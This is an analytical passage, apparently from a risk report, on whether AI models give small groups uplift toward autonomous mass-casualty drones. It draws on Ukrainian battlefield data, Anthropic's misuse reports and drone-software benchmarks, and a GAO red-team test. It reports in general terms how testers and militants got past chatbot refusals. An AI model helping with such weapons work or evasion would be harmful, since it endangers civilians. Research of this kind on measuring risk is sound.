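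One officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Most missions used three drones, and the largest used eight. Firstpost reported that Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, did not consider this a swarm in the strict sense but thought even limited coordination was a milestone.

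*Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) describes technology for dozens or even thousands of drones. No reported battlefield use comes close to that. Flying 1,000 drones at once would take 125 operators at eight drones each, or more than 330 at three each. That is far fewer than one pilot per drone, but it would still strain a small group, even without counting the people who prepare the drones. In mid-2026, CSIS still described the typical strike mission as having one pilot per drone.

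### Whether indiscriminate killing is easier

All of this evidence comes from armies, which Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks are a misleading guide to what terrorists could do. He argues that armies still use pilots because a battlefield drone has to spare its own side, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, and for now only people can do that well enough. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random needs almost none of these abilities, because the software only has to recognise a human being and reach them. Choussat concludes that ethics and military priorities hold back autonomous weapons fit for massacres more than engineering does, and that these weapons will arrive before ones that satisfy an army.

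He is right that killing at random is the easier task. CSIS also lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, and crowds of civilians use neither. The reported Ukrainian test is consistent with this, since its drones were set to attack everything. The caution of armies is therefore poor evidence of what a less scrupulous attacker could do.

Choussat's argument is weaker on how close such weapons are. He can point to working systems for most of the separate abilities. Software already tracks people and guides drones onto targets, and since at least 2022 drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people there. But the drones that search buildings typically cost tens of thousands of dollars and are built for reconnaissance. He forecasts that a disposable version for attacks "would likely be similarly inexpensive" to today's guidance modules.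 He describes the underlying technology as "already—or very nearly—ready" and says the remaining barrier is combining it all in one small, cheap machine.

Integrating the separate functions of an autonomous weapon could be a large barrier. If navigation, recognition and the final approach each work nine times in ten, and their failures are independent, all three work on about 73 per cent of flights. If each works eight times in ten, the figure is about 51 per cent. On most missions in Ukraine, a person fills in for the software on at least one of these functions, so its failures there matter less.

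For the same reason, the Ukrainian success rates can't be put straight into an estimate of deaths per weapon. They mostly describe what happens after people have found a target. Ukrainian crews get a great deal of help finding targets from Delta, a system that combines reports from reconnaissance drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, civilians and allied intelligence services. A drone that has to search for itself may find nobody. If it found someone on half of its flights and then hit them 75 per cent of the time, only 37.5 per cent of the drones would hit a person. The figure of one half is invented, because no one has published how often autonomous drones find people in a city.

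Short flight times make searching harder. Choussat calls energy the main limit on small drones, and says a typical armed one can fly for about 15 minutes and a tiny reconnaissance model for about half an hour. A piloted drone can fly to a place where scouts have already seen the enemy, but an autonomous one has to spend some of its flight time looking. Choussat thinks designers can solve this problem, but he cites no working weapon that combines their solutions with autonomous search.

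Recognition errors still matter to an indiscriminate attacker, because a drone that mistakes a statue for a person is wasted. CSIS found that fog, rain, snow and darkness can greatly reduce the performance of standard sensors, and that dense city streets, the setting for Choussat's argument, often confuse both sophisticated systems and trained operators. Recognition software also needs a steady supply of fresh data from real use to stay accurate. Russia can collect that data at the front every day, but a group in hiding cannot.

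An attacker who doesn't care who dies can also do without some of the coordination that an army needs, but still needs software that works. A thousand drones running the same program may all make the same mistake, which is unlikely with a thousand human pilots. Missions with eight drones reveal little about how often that would happen.

Russia's conduct is a partial test of Choussat's claim that ethics and military priorities are the main restraints on these weapons. Ethics does not seem to have restrained Russia much, since it kept using the V2U after civilians died. Yet Russia attacks Ukrainian cities mainly with Shahed-type drones, which fly fixed paths; CSIS counts about 5,300 of them in October 2025 alone. Drones that hunt people may not yet be good enough to use over a city. Or Russia may gain more from blowing up buildings and power stations, which would fit Choussat's point about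 military priorities but tell us little about a group that only wanted to kill people. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

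## How AI helps small groups with weapons engineering

Getting a cheap drone to navigate, recognise people and guide itself is largely a software problem, and frontier models are good at writing software. In 2026 Anthropic caught several teams using its Claude models to write code for weapons, so AI is clearly some help. It is much harder to tell how much, because very little of the evidence covers what people could have done without a model.

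### What counts as uplift

Uplift depends on what the same people could do without the model. A chatbot that repeats instructions from the first page of a web search provides almost no uplift, however alarming the instructions are. Uplift can be large even when a team of engineers would have succeeded anyway, for example if the model lets them finish in three months instead of a year.

Suppose 20 per cent of groups with an AI model manage to write working guidance software, and 15 per cent of similar groups manage it without one. The model has then raised the success rate by 5 percentage points. Someone who studied only the groups with a model might credit it with the full 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but most of the real evidence comes from studies without a comparison group.

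The best way to measure the difference a model makes is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets to use it. If people decide for themselves, the more determined or skilled may be the ones who use it, and the effect of those traits will be mistaken for the model's.

A trial should also compare a model with what people would realistically use without it, which includes search engines, textbooks, free software, colleagues and, increasingly, other AI models. The right comparison depends on the question. A test of one company's safeguards should compare its model with the best open-weight model an attacker could use instead, while an estimate of AI's overall effect on the risk should compare today's world with one that has only search engines. One company's model may add little to what attackers can do with open-weight models, even if AI as a whole has added a lot to the risk.

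Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This definition works for the cyberattacks in its September 2026 report because they had victims. It is hard to apply to weapons that nobody has used yet, so for those Anthropic mostly describes which parts of the engineering people gave to Claude. Readers can't tell from these descriptions how those people would have managed without it.

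A group can also gain from a model that is no better than a human helper. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, considers two ways future AI could make bomb plots more dangerous. AI could give plotters better technical help than they could otherwise get, and it could make them harder to detect, partly because they would have less need to contact other people for support. The second concern also applies to drones, because a group that doesn't need to recruit a programmer has one fewer person who might talk to the police.

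### Teams that already had engineers

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons software or specifications. They worked on a swarm of attack drones, guided rockets and missiles, a system for intercepting torpedoes, and software for jamming and suppressing air defences. In the other two, people used Claude to buy goods for Russian defence customers and to gather intelligence on a foreign microwave weapon.

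Most of these people were not working in small groups without state backing. Anthropic linked the air-defence software to Chinese military research institutions, and thinks the torpedo work was for a defence manufacturer hoping to sell to the Chinese navy. The Russian freelancers and the cell in Yemen are closer to the groups the claim is about.

Anthropic describes the Russian freelancers as a small, specialised team but gives no headcount. It linked nine accounts to them, eight of which did only ordinary freelance work. They started on the swarm in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic stopped the activity by August, so the project ran for at most three and a half months. The drones' software was meant to choose targets and order strikes without a person's approval, and to decide when to keep watching and when to return. The team loaded some of the software onto circuit boards, but Anthropic reports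 no test flight.

The team said that Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state technology programmes funded its work, but this is unverified. Anthropic believes the team also had ties to a regional university with a federal research centre. If the ministry did pay, this is a case of a state using contractors, rather than evidence of what a small group can do alone. Otherwise, a few freelancers got this far on their own and may have invented the funding to impress customers.

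The cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two kinds of longer-range missile. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of human software engineers to write the software that steers and stabilises a weapon in flight. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

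The cell then fired a guided rocket in a field test. The test apparently failed, because within hours the members were asking Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts it could link to the cell, which could stop further help from Claude, but by then the members had built simulation software that runs without Claude or an internet connection, and a ban could not take that away. One of the Chinese actors was also running another AI model on its own network, which Anthropic could not switch off.

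Anthropic says that across the weapons-development cases, people used Claude to work on software for hardware they already had and understood. The Yemen cell, for example, already had a rocket when it asked why the rocket had failed. These cases are therefore good evidence that a model can do programming for people who know what they want built, but poor evidence about beginners, who might not know what to ask for or notice when the answer was wrong.

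They also don't show how much time the model saved. The freelancers got a lot done in a few months, but nobody knows how long the same team would have taken with free software and its own programmers. In Yemen, the alternative might have been to hire engineers, wait longer or give up, and each would mean a different amount of uplift.

Anthropic is the only source for all of this. It passed information to authorities and other companies, but outsiders cannot check its account against the original conversations. Anthropic notes that discoveries of this kind used to come from governments, UN panels and investigators who worked from recovered hardware. Those investigators could examine a weapon but often had to guess how its makers had developed it. Anthropic could read what the Yemen cell typed, but it had only a limited view of the rest of the programme.

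Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how these cases look, since they advertise both Claude's ability to help weapons engineers and the company's vigilance in banning accounts. But Anthropic also admits that its safeguards let some of the work through, which is not flattering. The sample is a more serious problem, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and can find only people who use its own models. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computer would not appear in such a report.

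### How well models write weapons software

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) also tests directly how well models do this work, using three tasks with a simulated quadcopter. In each task, a model writes the flight software, receives the result of a test flight, then revises its code and tries again, with a fixed number of attempts. The conditions change slightly each time, so the model can't simply memorise one flight.

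The first task is to hit a vehicle on a road. The drone starts in the air a few hundred metres away, and someone has already marked the vehicle in the first image. The model's software only has to fly the final approach, which is the job engineers have automated most successfully in Ukraine. Four of the five models were Anthropic's own, and the fifth, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

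| Share of launches that hit the vehicle | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Moving at road speed, easy to see | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hard to see against the background | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Scores varied widely between models and between settings. Opus 5 hit the parked vehicle four times out of five, but no model could reliably hit one that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. The scores include early launches, when a model was still fixing its mistakes, so its finished software may have been better than its average score.

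The 80 per cent is not comparable with the 70–80 per cent that CSIS reported for guided drones in Ukraine, because the Ukrainian crews were attacking soldiers who were trying not to be hit, while the simulated target was a brightly coloured car in an empty field. Anthropic says the simulation's graphics were far simpler than reality, which makes the task easier in some ways, though it also says that vehicles are easier to hide in the simulation and that many real drones have better cameras.

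In the second task, the software had to find a target and drop a simulated load within five metres of it. When the target was stationary and clearly marked, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded on essentially every flight and Kimi K3 on 83 per cent. With a moving target, Opus 5 succeeded on 76 per cent of flights and Kimi K3 on 53 per cent. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28 per cent of flights and every other model on 7 per cent or less.

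The third task was to fly to a destination despite interference with satellite navigation. Every model except Sonnet 5 could reach the destination when the signal was clean. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 still got within five metres on about a third of its flights, but Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model coped with the most deceptive interference.

Frontier models can therefore write working code for several of a drone crew's jobs, at least in easy conditions. But Anthropic tested these jobs separately, so the results don't show that a model could combine them in one small machine. Choussat sees that combination as the remaining barrier. The tests also used vehicles and marked points as targets, so they provide little evidence about finding and hitting a person in a street.

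Anthropic calls its results a floor because the models worked without the internet, existing code to build on or a human partner, who it thinks could have corrected many of the weaker models' mistakes. This is a good argument that people and models could achieve more together, but a weaker one about uplift, because the internet and existing code would also help a group that had no model. If free software already did a task well, a model that could write the same software from scratch would add little. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly. To do so, it would have needed engineers to attempt the same tasks with and without a model.

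The tests are more useful for comparing models. Kimi K3 was far behind Opus 5 on guidance, but much closer on the easier versions of the drop. Anthropic expects open-weight models to close the gap eventually, and if they do, banning accounts will achieve less. Anthropic has a stake in this argument, since it sells closed models and uses the results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in advanced chips. But it ran every model on the same simulated flights, so the ranking is harder to dismiss than a general warning.

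A second set of tests measured how well models can locate people. This ability matters mainly to groups that want to kill a particular person, which Fishman considers a likelier danger than killing at random. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres when estimating where outdoor photographs were taken. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places from street images, have a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar but not identical task. Given a week of someone's Twitter posts, the best models could locate that person's home with a median error of about 20 kilometres.

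An error of 20 kilometres is much too large for aiming a weapon. But in 8 per cent of cases, at least one of the six models came within a kilometre, usually because the person had mentioned a street, a venue or a university building. The models are also fast. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to analyse a set of simulated social media accounts that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Such help might be more valuable to a small group that cannot afford a team of analysts than to a government.

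### People without engineering training

A model that helps engineers work faster changes the risk less than one that lets untrained people do engineering. The evidence about untrained people is harder to interpret, partly because the best-known studies of terrorists and chatbots focus on explosives and planning and cover drones only briefly.

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge studied how Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, uses AI. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published her study, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, on 10 July 2026. She conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, most of whom she interviewed more than once. Boko Haram's factions hold territory and can send 200 fighters on a single operation, so they are much larger than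 a small group, but they lack a state's industrial resources.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises accounts from former members of the group. They said both main factions had set up special units that questioned ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other models and turned the answers into advice for commanders. The units asked about explosives, captured equipment, tactics and what had gone wrong in earlier attacks. Trained users could often get round a model's refusals. ASIS International adds that some former members said AI had helped with armed drones.

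Foreign jihadists came to the groups' camps to teach selected commanders, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. A former militant quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* remembered a projector and a big screen. Others were enthusiastic about the results, including a former fighter quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

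This is unusually direct evidence that an armed group is using AI, but much weaker evidence that AI made the group more capable. The study does not measure how much AI helped, or claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The former members believed their explosives had become more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. But the AI models arrived with foreign instructors, through networks that had long spread knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics between armed groups, so some of the improvement may have come from the instructors themselves.

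An example from one former fighter shows how hard it is to separate these causes. His group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. He said the group learned from AI that 20 men were sometimes enough, but its commanders might have learned that from the losses.

ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved with the groups in 2024, although some accounts mention training as late as 2025. Their experience was therefore mostly with much weaker models than today's, and with older safeguards.

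CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups relying on commercial and open-source tools as these become part of everyday software. Juelich found that Boko Haram had adopted AI faster and more systematically than earlier analysts thought. Both can be true because a group can use a tool constantly and gain a little each time. But small gains in conventional attacks would not show that the group was getting closer to weapons of mass destruction.

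In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, posed as attackers and secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the systems to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four systems refused some requests or restricted the investigators in other ways, but the investigators got around the safeguards and obtained usable information from each system in less than 12 hours.

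The GAO published its report on 18 November 2026 and called the resulting plans "largely viable". One of the two grid plans proposed drones and the other firearms, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). No published account mentions a drone that would choose its own targets, so the test is more relevant to planning than to engineering.

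The investigators checked the plans with experts and visited some of the sites, but did not test every instruction. They found that one plan gave a date when the expected event was not taking place, and that others had inaccurate maps or overlooked walls. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports the GAO's caution that it had assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether an attack would succeed.

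The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed. OpenAI complained about this, and the GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that someone could use in an attack. Both points can be true, because a professional investigator may be better than a novice at knowing which answers to trust and how to fill the gaps.

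The most important objection came from Anthropic, which said that the GAO could not measure uplift because it had no group working without a chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Investigators who spent the same 12 hours with a search engine might have produced plans just as good, or much worse ones. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. It also agreed that it had run too few tests to draw statistical conclusions or rank the four companies.

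All four companies said they had improved their systems since the test. OpenAI ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, but it did this check itself. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content, and asked for enough detail to reproduce the results. The GAO's test is strong evidence that safeguards sometimes failed in spring 2026, but it can't show whether the people who got past them learned much they could not have found elsewhere.

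Hong and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that the GAO's test lacked, but in biology. In their randomised trial, published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Access to a model made no significant difference on the trial's main measure. This result is the best reason to doubt that an impressive answer from a chatbot makes a beginner competent.

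A result that isn't significant does not prove that the effect is zero, and a trial of this size could easily miss an effect large enough to worry about. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of people succeeded without a model and 20 per cent succeeded with one. With about 76 people in each group, a standard statistical test would detect this doubling only about 40 per cent of the time.

The models in the trial are also old. In Anthropic's guidance test, one of the company's models hit the parked vehicle on 5 per cent of launches and another on 80 per cent, so a result from one model may not hold for a better one. Laboratory work also depends heavily on manual skill, which a chatbot can only advise on, whereas a model can write software and often test it too. The trial is therefore probably a better guide to whether novices could assemble a weapon with a model's advice than to whether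 they could get its software written.

There does not appear to be a published randomised trial of uplift in weapons engineering, but Anthropic has run two related exercises. Project Fetch, published in November 2025, measured how much Claude helped Anthropic staff perform complex tasks with a robot dog, though it did not involve a weapon. Drone-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic developed later, measures how close AI is to piloting drones by itself, not how much it helps a person build one.

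Researchers could better estimate how much AI helps with weapons engineering without building anything dangerous. They could give beginners and engineers a harmless drone task of similar difficulty and randomly assign each participant a frontier model, an open-weight model or only a search engine. Counting successes and hours would show whether a model mainly saves engineers time or also enables beginners to do something they otherwise couldn't. Current evidence mostly supports the claim that models save engineers time, but leaves open whether they give beginners new abilities.

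### From software to a working weapon

The effect of uplift in software could depend on what a group can already do. In the earlier illustration, a group that wanted to kill many people had an even chance of succeeding at each of five remaining steps, or a 1 in 32 chance overall. If a model made success at the design step certain, the overall chance would double to 1 in 16. A group of beginners might have only a 1 in 100 chance at the design step and even chances at the other four, or a 1 in 1,600 chance overall. The same help would raise its chance a hundredfold, also to 1 in 16.

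The largest possible increase in risk therefore comes from beginners, for whom the evidence is weakest. But beginners are unlikely to have an even chance at the other steps. If they also had only a 1 in 100 chance of making enough weapons, the model would raise their overall chance of success from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 800. That is still a hundredfold increase, but most of these groups would still fail to make enough weapons.

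Current models probably help people who already have some skill more than they help beginners. Anthropic thinks a human partner could correct many of the mistakes its weaker models made, and an engineer is more likely than a beginner to be able to do this. An engineer can also tell whether software, hardware or weather caused a failed flight. The Yemen cell had enough expertise to launch a rocket and ask sensible questions about it afterwards, but the cell still apparently failed.

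Testing is also much easier in simulation than on real hardware. In Anthropic's guidance task, the model got twelve launches and received a complete record after each one. A group that crashed twelve real drones would have to repair or replace them and find somewhere to fly them without attracting attention. It might also recover only part of the record. Errors that a simulation leaves out, such as a loose connection or unexpected glare on the camera, appear only in real flights. Anthropic therefore accepts that a weapon has to be tested on hardware if it must work reliably on a battlefield.

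AI can help with some of the work outside engineering. In the Russian purchasing case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, compare prices and write the paperwork for tenders of roughly 40 items each, work a clerk would otherwise have done. Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because each request looked like ordinary business. But the design bureau still needed money, suppliers willing to sell and somewhere to deliver the goods.

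Once a program works on one drone, a group can load it onto 10,000 identical ones, but somebody still has to build the drones. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, and leaves open whether AI models will help people overcome it.

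## What still stops small groups

A small group with working software would still have to pay for thousands of weapons, assemble and test them, and hide the whole project. No group is known to have tried this with drones. The nearest precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, a sect that tried to kill large numbers of people with chemical and biological weapons and had far more money and talent than most terrorist groups have.

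### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect with tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and took in hundreds of millions of dollars. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*).

The sect had wanted more than sarin. Later that year, investigators told a US Senate panel that the sect had tried to get American technology, Russian weapons of mass destruction and Australian uranium ore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*. It also ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a state. The programme failed repeatedly, but Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that this did not deter the sect.

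Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, stressed the practical skill that biology demands. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemical weapons were more accessible because trained people can follow a recipe, and Aum's chemists did produce a nerve agent. Accounts of the Tokyo attack generally agree that the sect rushed it because it expected a police raid, and that the agent was impure and spread poorly, which kept the death toll low. The risk of discovery therefore made the sect's problems with production and delivery worse.

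With a purer agent and more time, Aum might have killed many more than 13 people in Tokyo. It had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto nine months earlier, and the police had not shut it down. A drone attack is also less vulnerable to a single mistake. One bad batch can ruin a whole chemical attack, but a fault in one drone leaves the others working unless it is in software they all share.

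### Armed groups and their drones

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and the investigators of Conflict Armament Research counted 65 criminal, rebel and terrorist groups with drone capabilities in a 2024 report, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Armed groups can easily get drones, since shops sell them, but killing large numbers of people with them has been much harder.

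The Islamic State carried out its first successful drone attack in combat in 2016, killing two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, according to Ware's *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (2019). It announced a dedicated drone division the next year. Its members flew the drones by remote control, using them to drop explosives, watch targets for artillery and car bombers, and film the results for propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of the group's use of technology, point out that it had no state sponsor. But at its height it governed, and could tax, more people than live in New York City.

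Thirteen drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, including one at Khmeimim, in January 2018. The drones had no pilots. Ware writes that satellite navigation guided them along a preprogrammed route, so they did not choose their targets either. Russia reported no injuries. Ware describes the attackers only as an unidentified rebel group, so it is unclear whether they held territory or had a foreign sponsor.

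The Houthis, who rule much of northern Yemen, are closer to a state's armed forces than to a small group. UN investigators and Western governments say Iran has armed them for years, which Iran denies. Their long-range drones usually follow preset routes, and one killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024. They have also begun to supply others. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) reports that in 2024 the authorities in Puntland, a region of Somalia, intercepted five armed commercial drones that the Houthis had sent to terrorists there.

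Drone attacks in West Africa increased sharply in 2025. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, launched its first exploding drone in 2023. Solano cites a Moroccan think tank that counted more than 30 drone attacks in the region between September 2023 and June 2025, with 82 per cent of them in the last four months of that period. One was part of an assault on a Malian army base at Boulikessi that killed more than 100 soldiers. In October 2025 the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) used armed drones in simultaneous attacks on four Nigerian positions. The group killed five soldiers and lost 50 fighters. Neither toll distinguishes deaths caused by drones from those in ground fighting.

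Both West African groups hold territory, and neither has a known state sponsor. Two researchers suspect that JNIM already uses open-source AI to modify its drones. Broekaert and Clarke think this claim needs more evidence, and they know of no clear case of the Islamic State using fully autonomous drones.

The plot against a martial arts event at the White House in June 2026 involved people much more like the small groups in the claim. Prosecutors allege that they planned to set off drones over one side of the event, then shoot at officials as the crowd fled towards the other. A grand jury indicted eight men on 9 July, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies Related to Plot* (2026). Everyone accused has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV's *How FBI Uncovered Plot To Attack Trump Event*.

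The drones were the least developed part of the alleged plan. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reviewed the first criminal complaints and found plenty of guns and ammunition but no confirmed explosive drone, although the FBI's director said the bureau had stopped drones armed with explosives. One man had allegedly told the others that he had a single drone and was working on more. The plan called for five teams of three, each with a drone operator, so people would have flown the drones.

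| Group | Who flew the drones | Reported deaths | Held territory | State sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq, 2016 | Pilots | 2 in its first successful attack | Yes | None |
| Syrian rebels, Khmeimim, 2018 | Nobody; preset route | None, according to Russia | Unclear | Unclear |
| Houthis, Tel Aviv, 2024 | Probably nobody; preset route | 1 | Yes | Iran |
| JNIM, Boulikessi, 2025 | Apparently pilots | Over 100, including ground fighting | Yes | None known |
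| ISWAP, Nigeria, 2025 | Apparently pilots | 5, including ground fighting | Yes | None known |
| White House plotters, 2026 | Pilots planned | 0 | No | None alleged |

Groups with territory have places to train, store weapons and learn from failure, which probably explains much of this pattern. But attackers don't need territory to fly a few drones at one person. Somebody tried to kill Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro with exploding drones in August 2018. In 2019, police in Pennsylvania arrested a man who, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun, had fitted homemade explosives to a commercial drone to bomb his former girlfriend's house.

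The deadliest recent case the newspaper mentions is a drone attack on a hospital in Sudan, which killed 64 civilians in March 2026. Sudan's army and the paramilitary force it is fighting both use drones, and both have far more resources than a small group. Even so, the attack killed far fewer than 1,000 people, the toll that would require 8,000 weapons under the illustrative values used earlier.

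### Intent

Most terrorists do not want to kill as many people as possible, because, as Fishman argues, they want a political effect. In the CSIS brief of July 2026, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian add that even very violent groups have supporters whom they would rather not kill. They worry more about groups without such supporters, including apocalyptic cults and what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want to bring about its collapse.

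This argument mainly concerns biological attacks, and part of it is weaker for drones. A disease can spread to the attackers' own supporters, but a drone attacks only within its range and might be able to spare some categories of people. A group that would never release a pathogen could therefore be willing to launch thousands of drones. Ware argues that distance from the victims could also weaken the attackers' reluctance to kill.

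Today's AI models do little to lower this barrier. A chatbot that validates grievances might help turn a few more people violent, but Byman and Subrahmanian note that exposure to extremist material rarely makes people violent. Autonomous weapons could lower the barrier later if they become cheap and selective enough to appeal to groups that reject indiscriminate weapons.

### Money and restricted materials

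Lack of money stops some groups, but it would not have stopped Aum. DroneXL mentions Pentagon warnings that an adversary can turn an ordinary drone into a weapon for a few hundred dollars. At an assumed $500 each, 8,000 weapons would cost $4 million and 80,000 would cost $40 million. Aum could have paid $40 million several times over.

The White House plotters could not have paid either. One of them allegedly told the others that $1,300 would cover the drones and the explosives. Prosecutors describe tiny sums too: the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* mentions $1,200 in cash, of which $100 went on petrol for a drive to collect the drone operator. Vice President JD Vance, however, said that 23 people could not have got so far "without some serious funding", according to Reuters' *FBI says it thwarted plot to attack White House UFC event* (2026).

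AI already lowers the cost of software, since a group may not have to pay programmers, but this does not make the hardware much cheaper. AI could also help a group raise money by making phishing messages and appeals from fake charities more convincing. Byman and Subrahmanian expect more fraud of this kind, but they think terrorists are generally worse at it than professional criminals and that financial surveillance is improving.

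Restricted materials are a smaller obstacle for drones than for nuclear weapons, because most drone parts are ordinary merchandise. The main exception is the explosive, which many governments license and track. Explosives are much easier to find in a war zone, which helps explain why insurgents in Iraq and the Sahel could arm their drones while the alleged plotters in the United States apparently had not. AI can help someone look for sellers and fill in forms, as it did for the Moscow design bureau, but it cannot supply an explosive, and a seller who obeys the law will still refuse. AI has barely weakened this barrier, and better AI advice would weaken it only for materials that a group can make from legal purchases.

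### Manufacture and testing

For drones, the biggest barrier is probably the number needed. Suppose that assembling, charging and checking each weapon takes five hours. Preparing 8,000 weapons would then take 40,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 20 people. Preparing 80,000 in the same time would take 200 people. Some sects have that many members, but the workers would need premises, wages and somewhere to store the finished weapons, and all of them would have to keep the work secret. Buying finished drones would save most of the labour, but the group would have to make thousands of purchases without raising suspicion.

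Broekaert and Clarke describe a "Gray Swan", an unlikely but foreseeable event, in which an Islamic State cell launches a swarm of dozens or hundreds of semi-autonomous drones. A mass killing with drones would have to be much larger than even this extreme scenario. With the same values as before, 500 drones would kill about 60 people. That would be among the worst terrorist attacks in recent American history, though a single gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

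AI does very little today to help small groups with the physical work of building weapons. Desktop machines help somewhat, and one of the alleged White House plotters received a 3D printer for making drone parts, but someone still has to run the printer and assemble the parts. Robots that could do the assembly might lower this barrier later, but a group would first have to acquire them, which would cost money and might attract attention.

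Testing is also difficult. Broekaert and Clarke divide a terrorist group's adoption of a new technology into four phases: early attempts go wrong, the group refines its methods, its use of the technology rises sharply, and the group adapts as the authorities find countermeasures. The Islamic State and JNIM could go through these phases because they were at war. If a drone failed, they could try another the next day. A cell preparing a single surprise attack in a peaceful country doesn't get that practice, and its rehearsals could give it away.

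Simulation already makes it easier to test the software in private, but it helps much less with testing the hardware. It also can't show whether a few dozen people can launch thousands of real weapons within minutes, and a group could hardly rehearse such a launch in secret. More realistic simulators might later reduce the number of real flights a group needs, but probably not to zero.

### Skilled people

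Danzig's remark about bacteria concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The Islamic State's car bombs depended on such skills. Its engineers improved the bombs by trial and error for years, but towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017 the bombs became cruder and less lethal. Broekaert and Clarke attribute this mainly to the deaths of many skilled engineers, whose experience was lost.

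AI lowers the skill barrier unevenly. It can already do much of a programmer's work, and a group that relies on it would not lose those skills if air strikes killed its engineers, as happened in Mosul. AI's help with practical work is less certain, because someone who has never repaired a part may not be able to fix it from a written explanation of why it keeps failing. Later models could make up for some of this inexperience by watching a beginner through a camera and correcting each mistake.

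Skill may also matter less than it seems once a group has a little. The Justice Department says one of the alleged White House plotters had experience building and flying drones. The group still seems to have had only one drone a few days before the event, so the lack of a skilled person cannot have been its only problem.

### Secrecy

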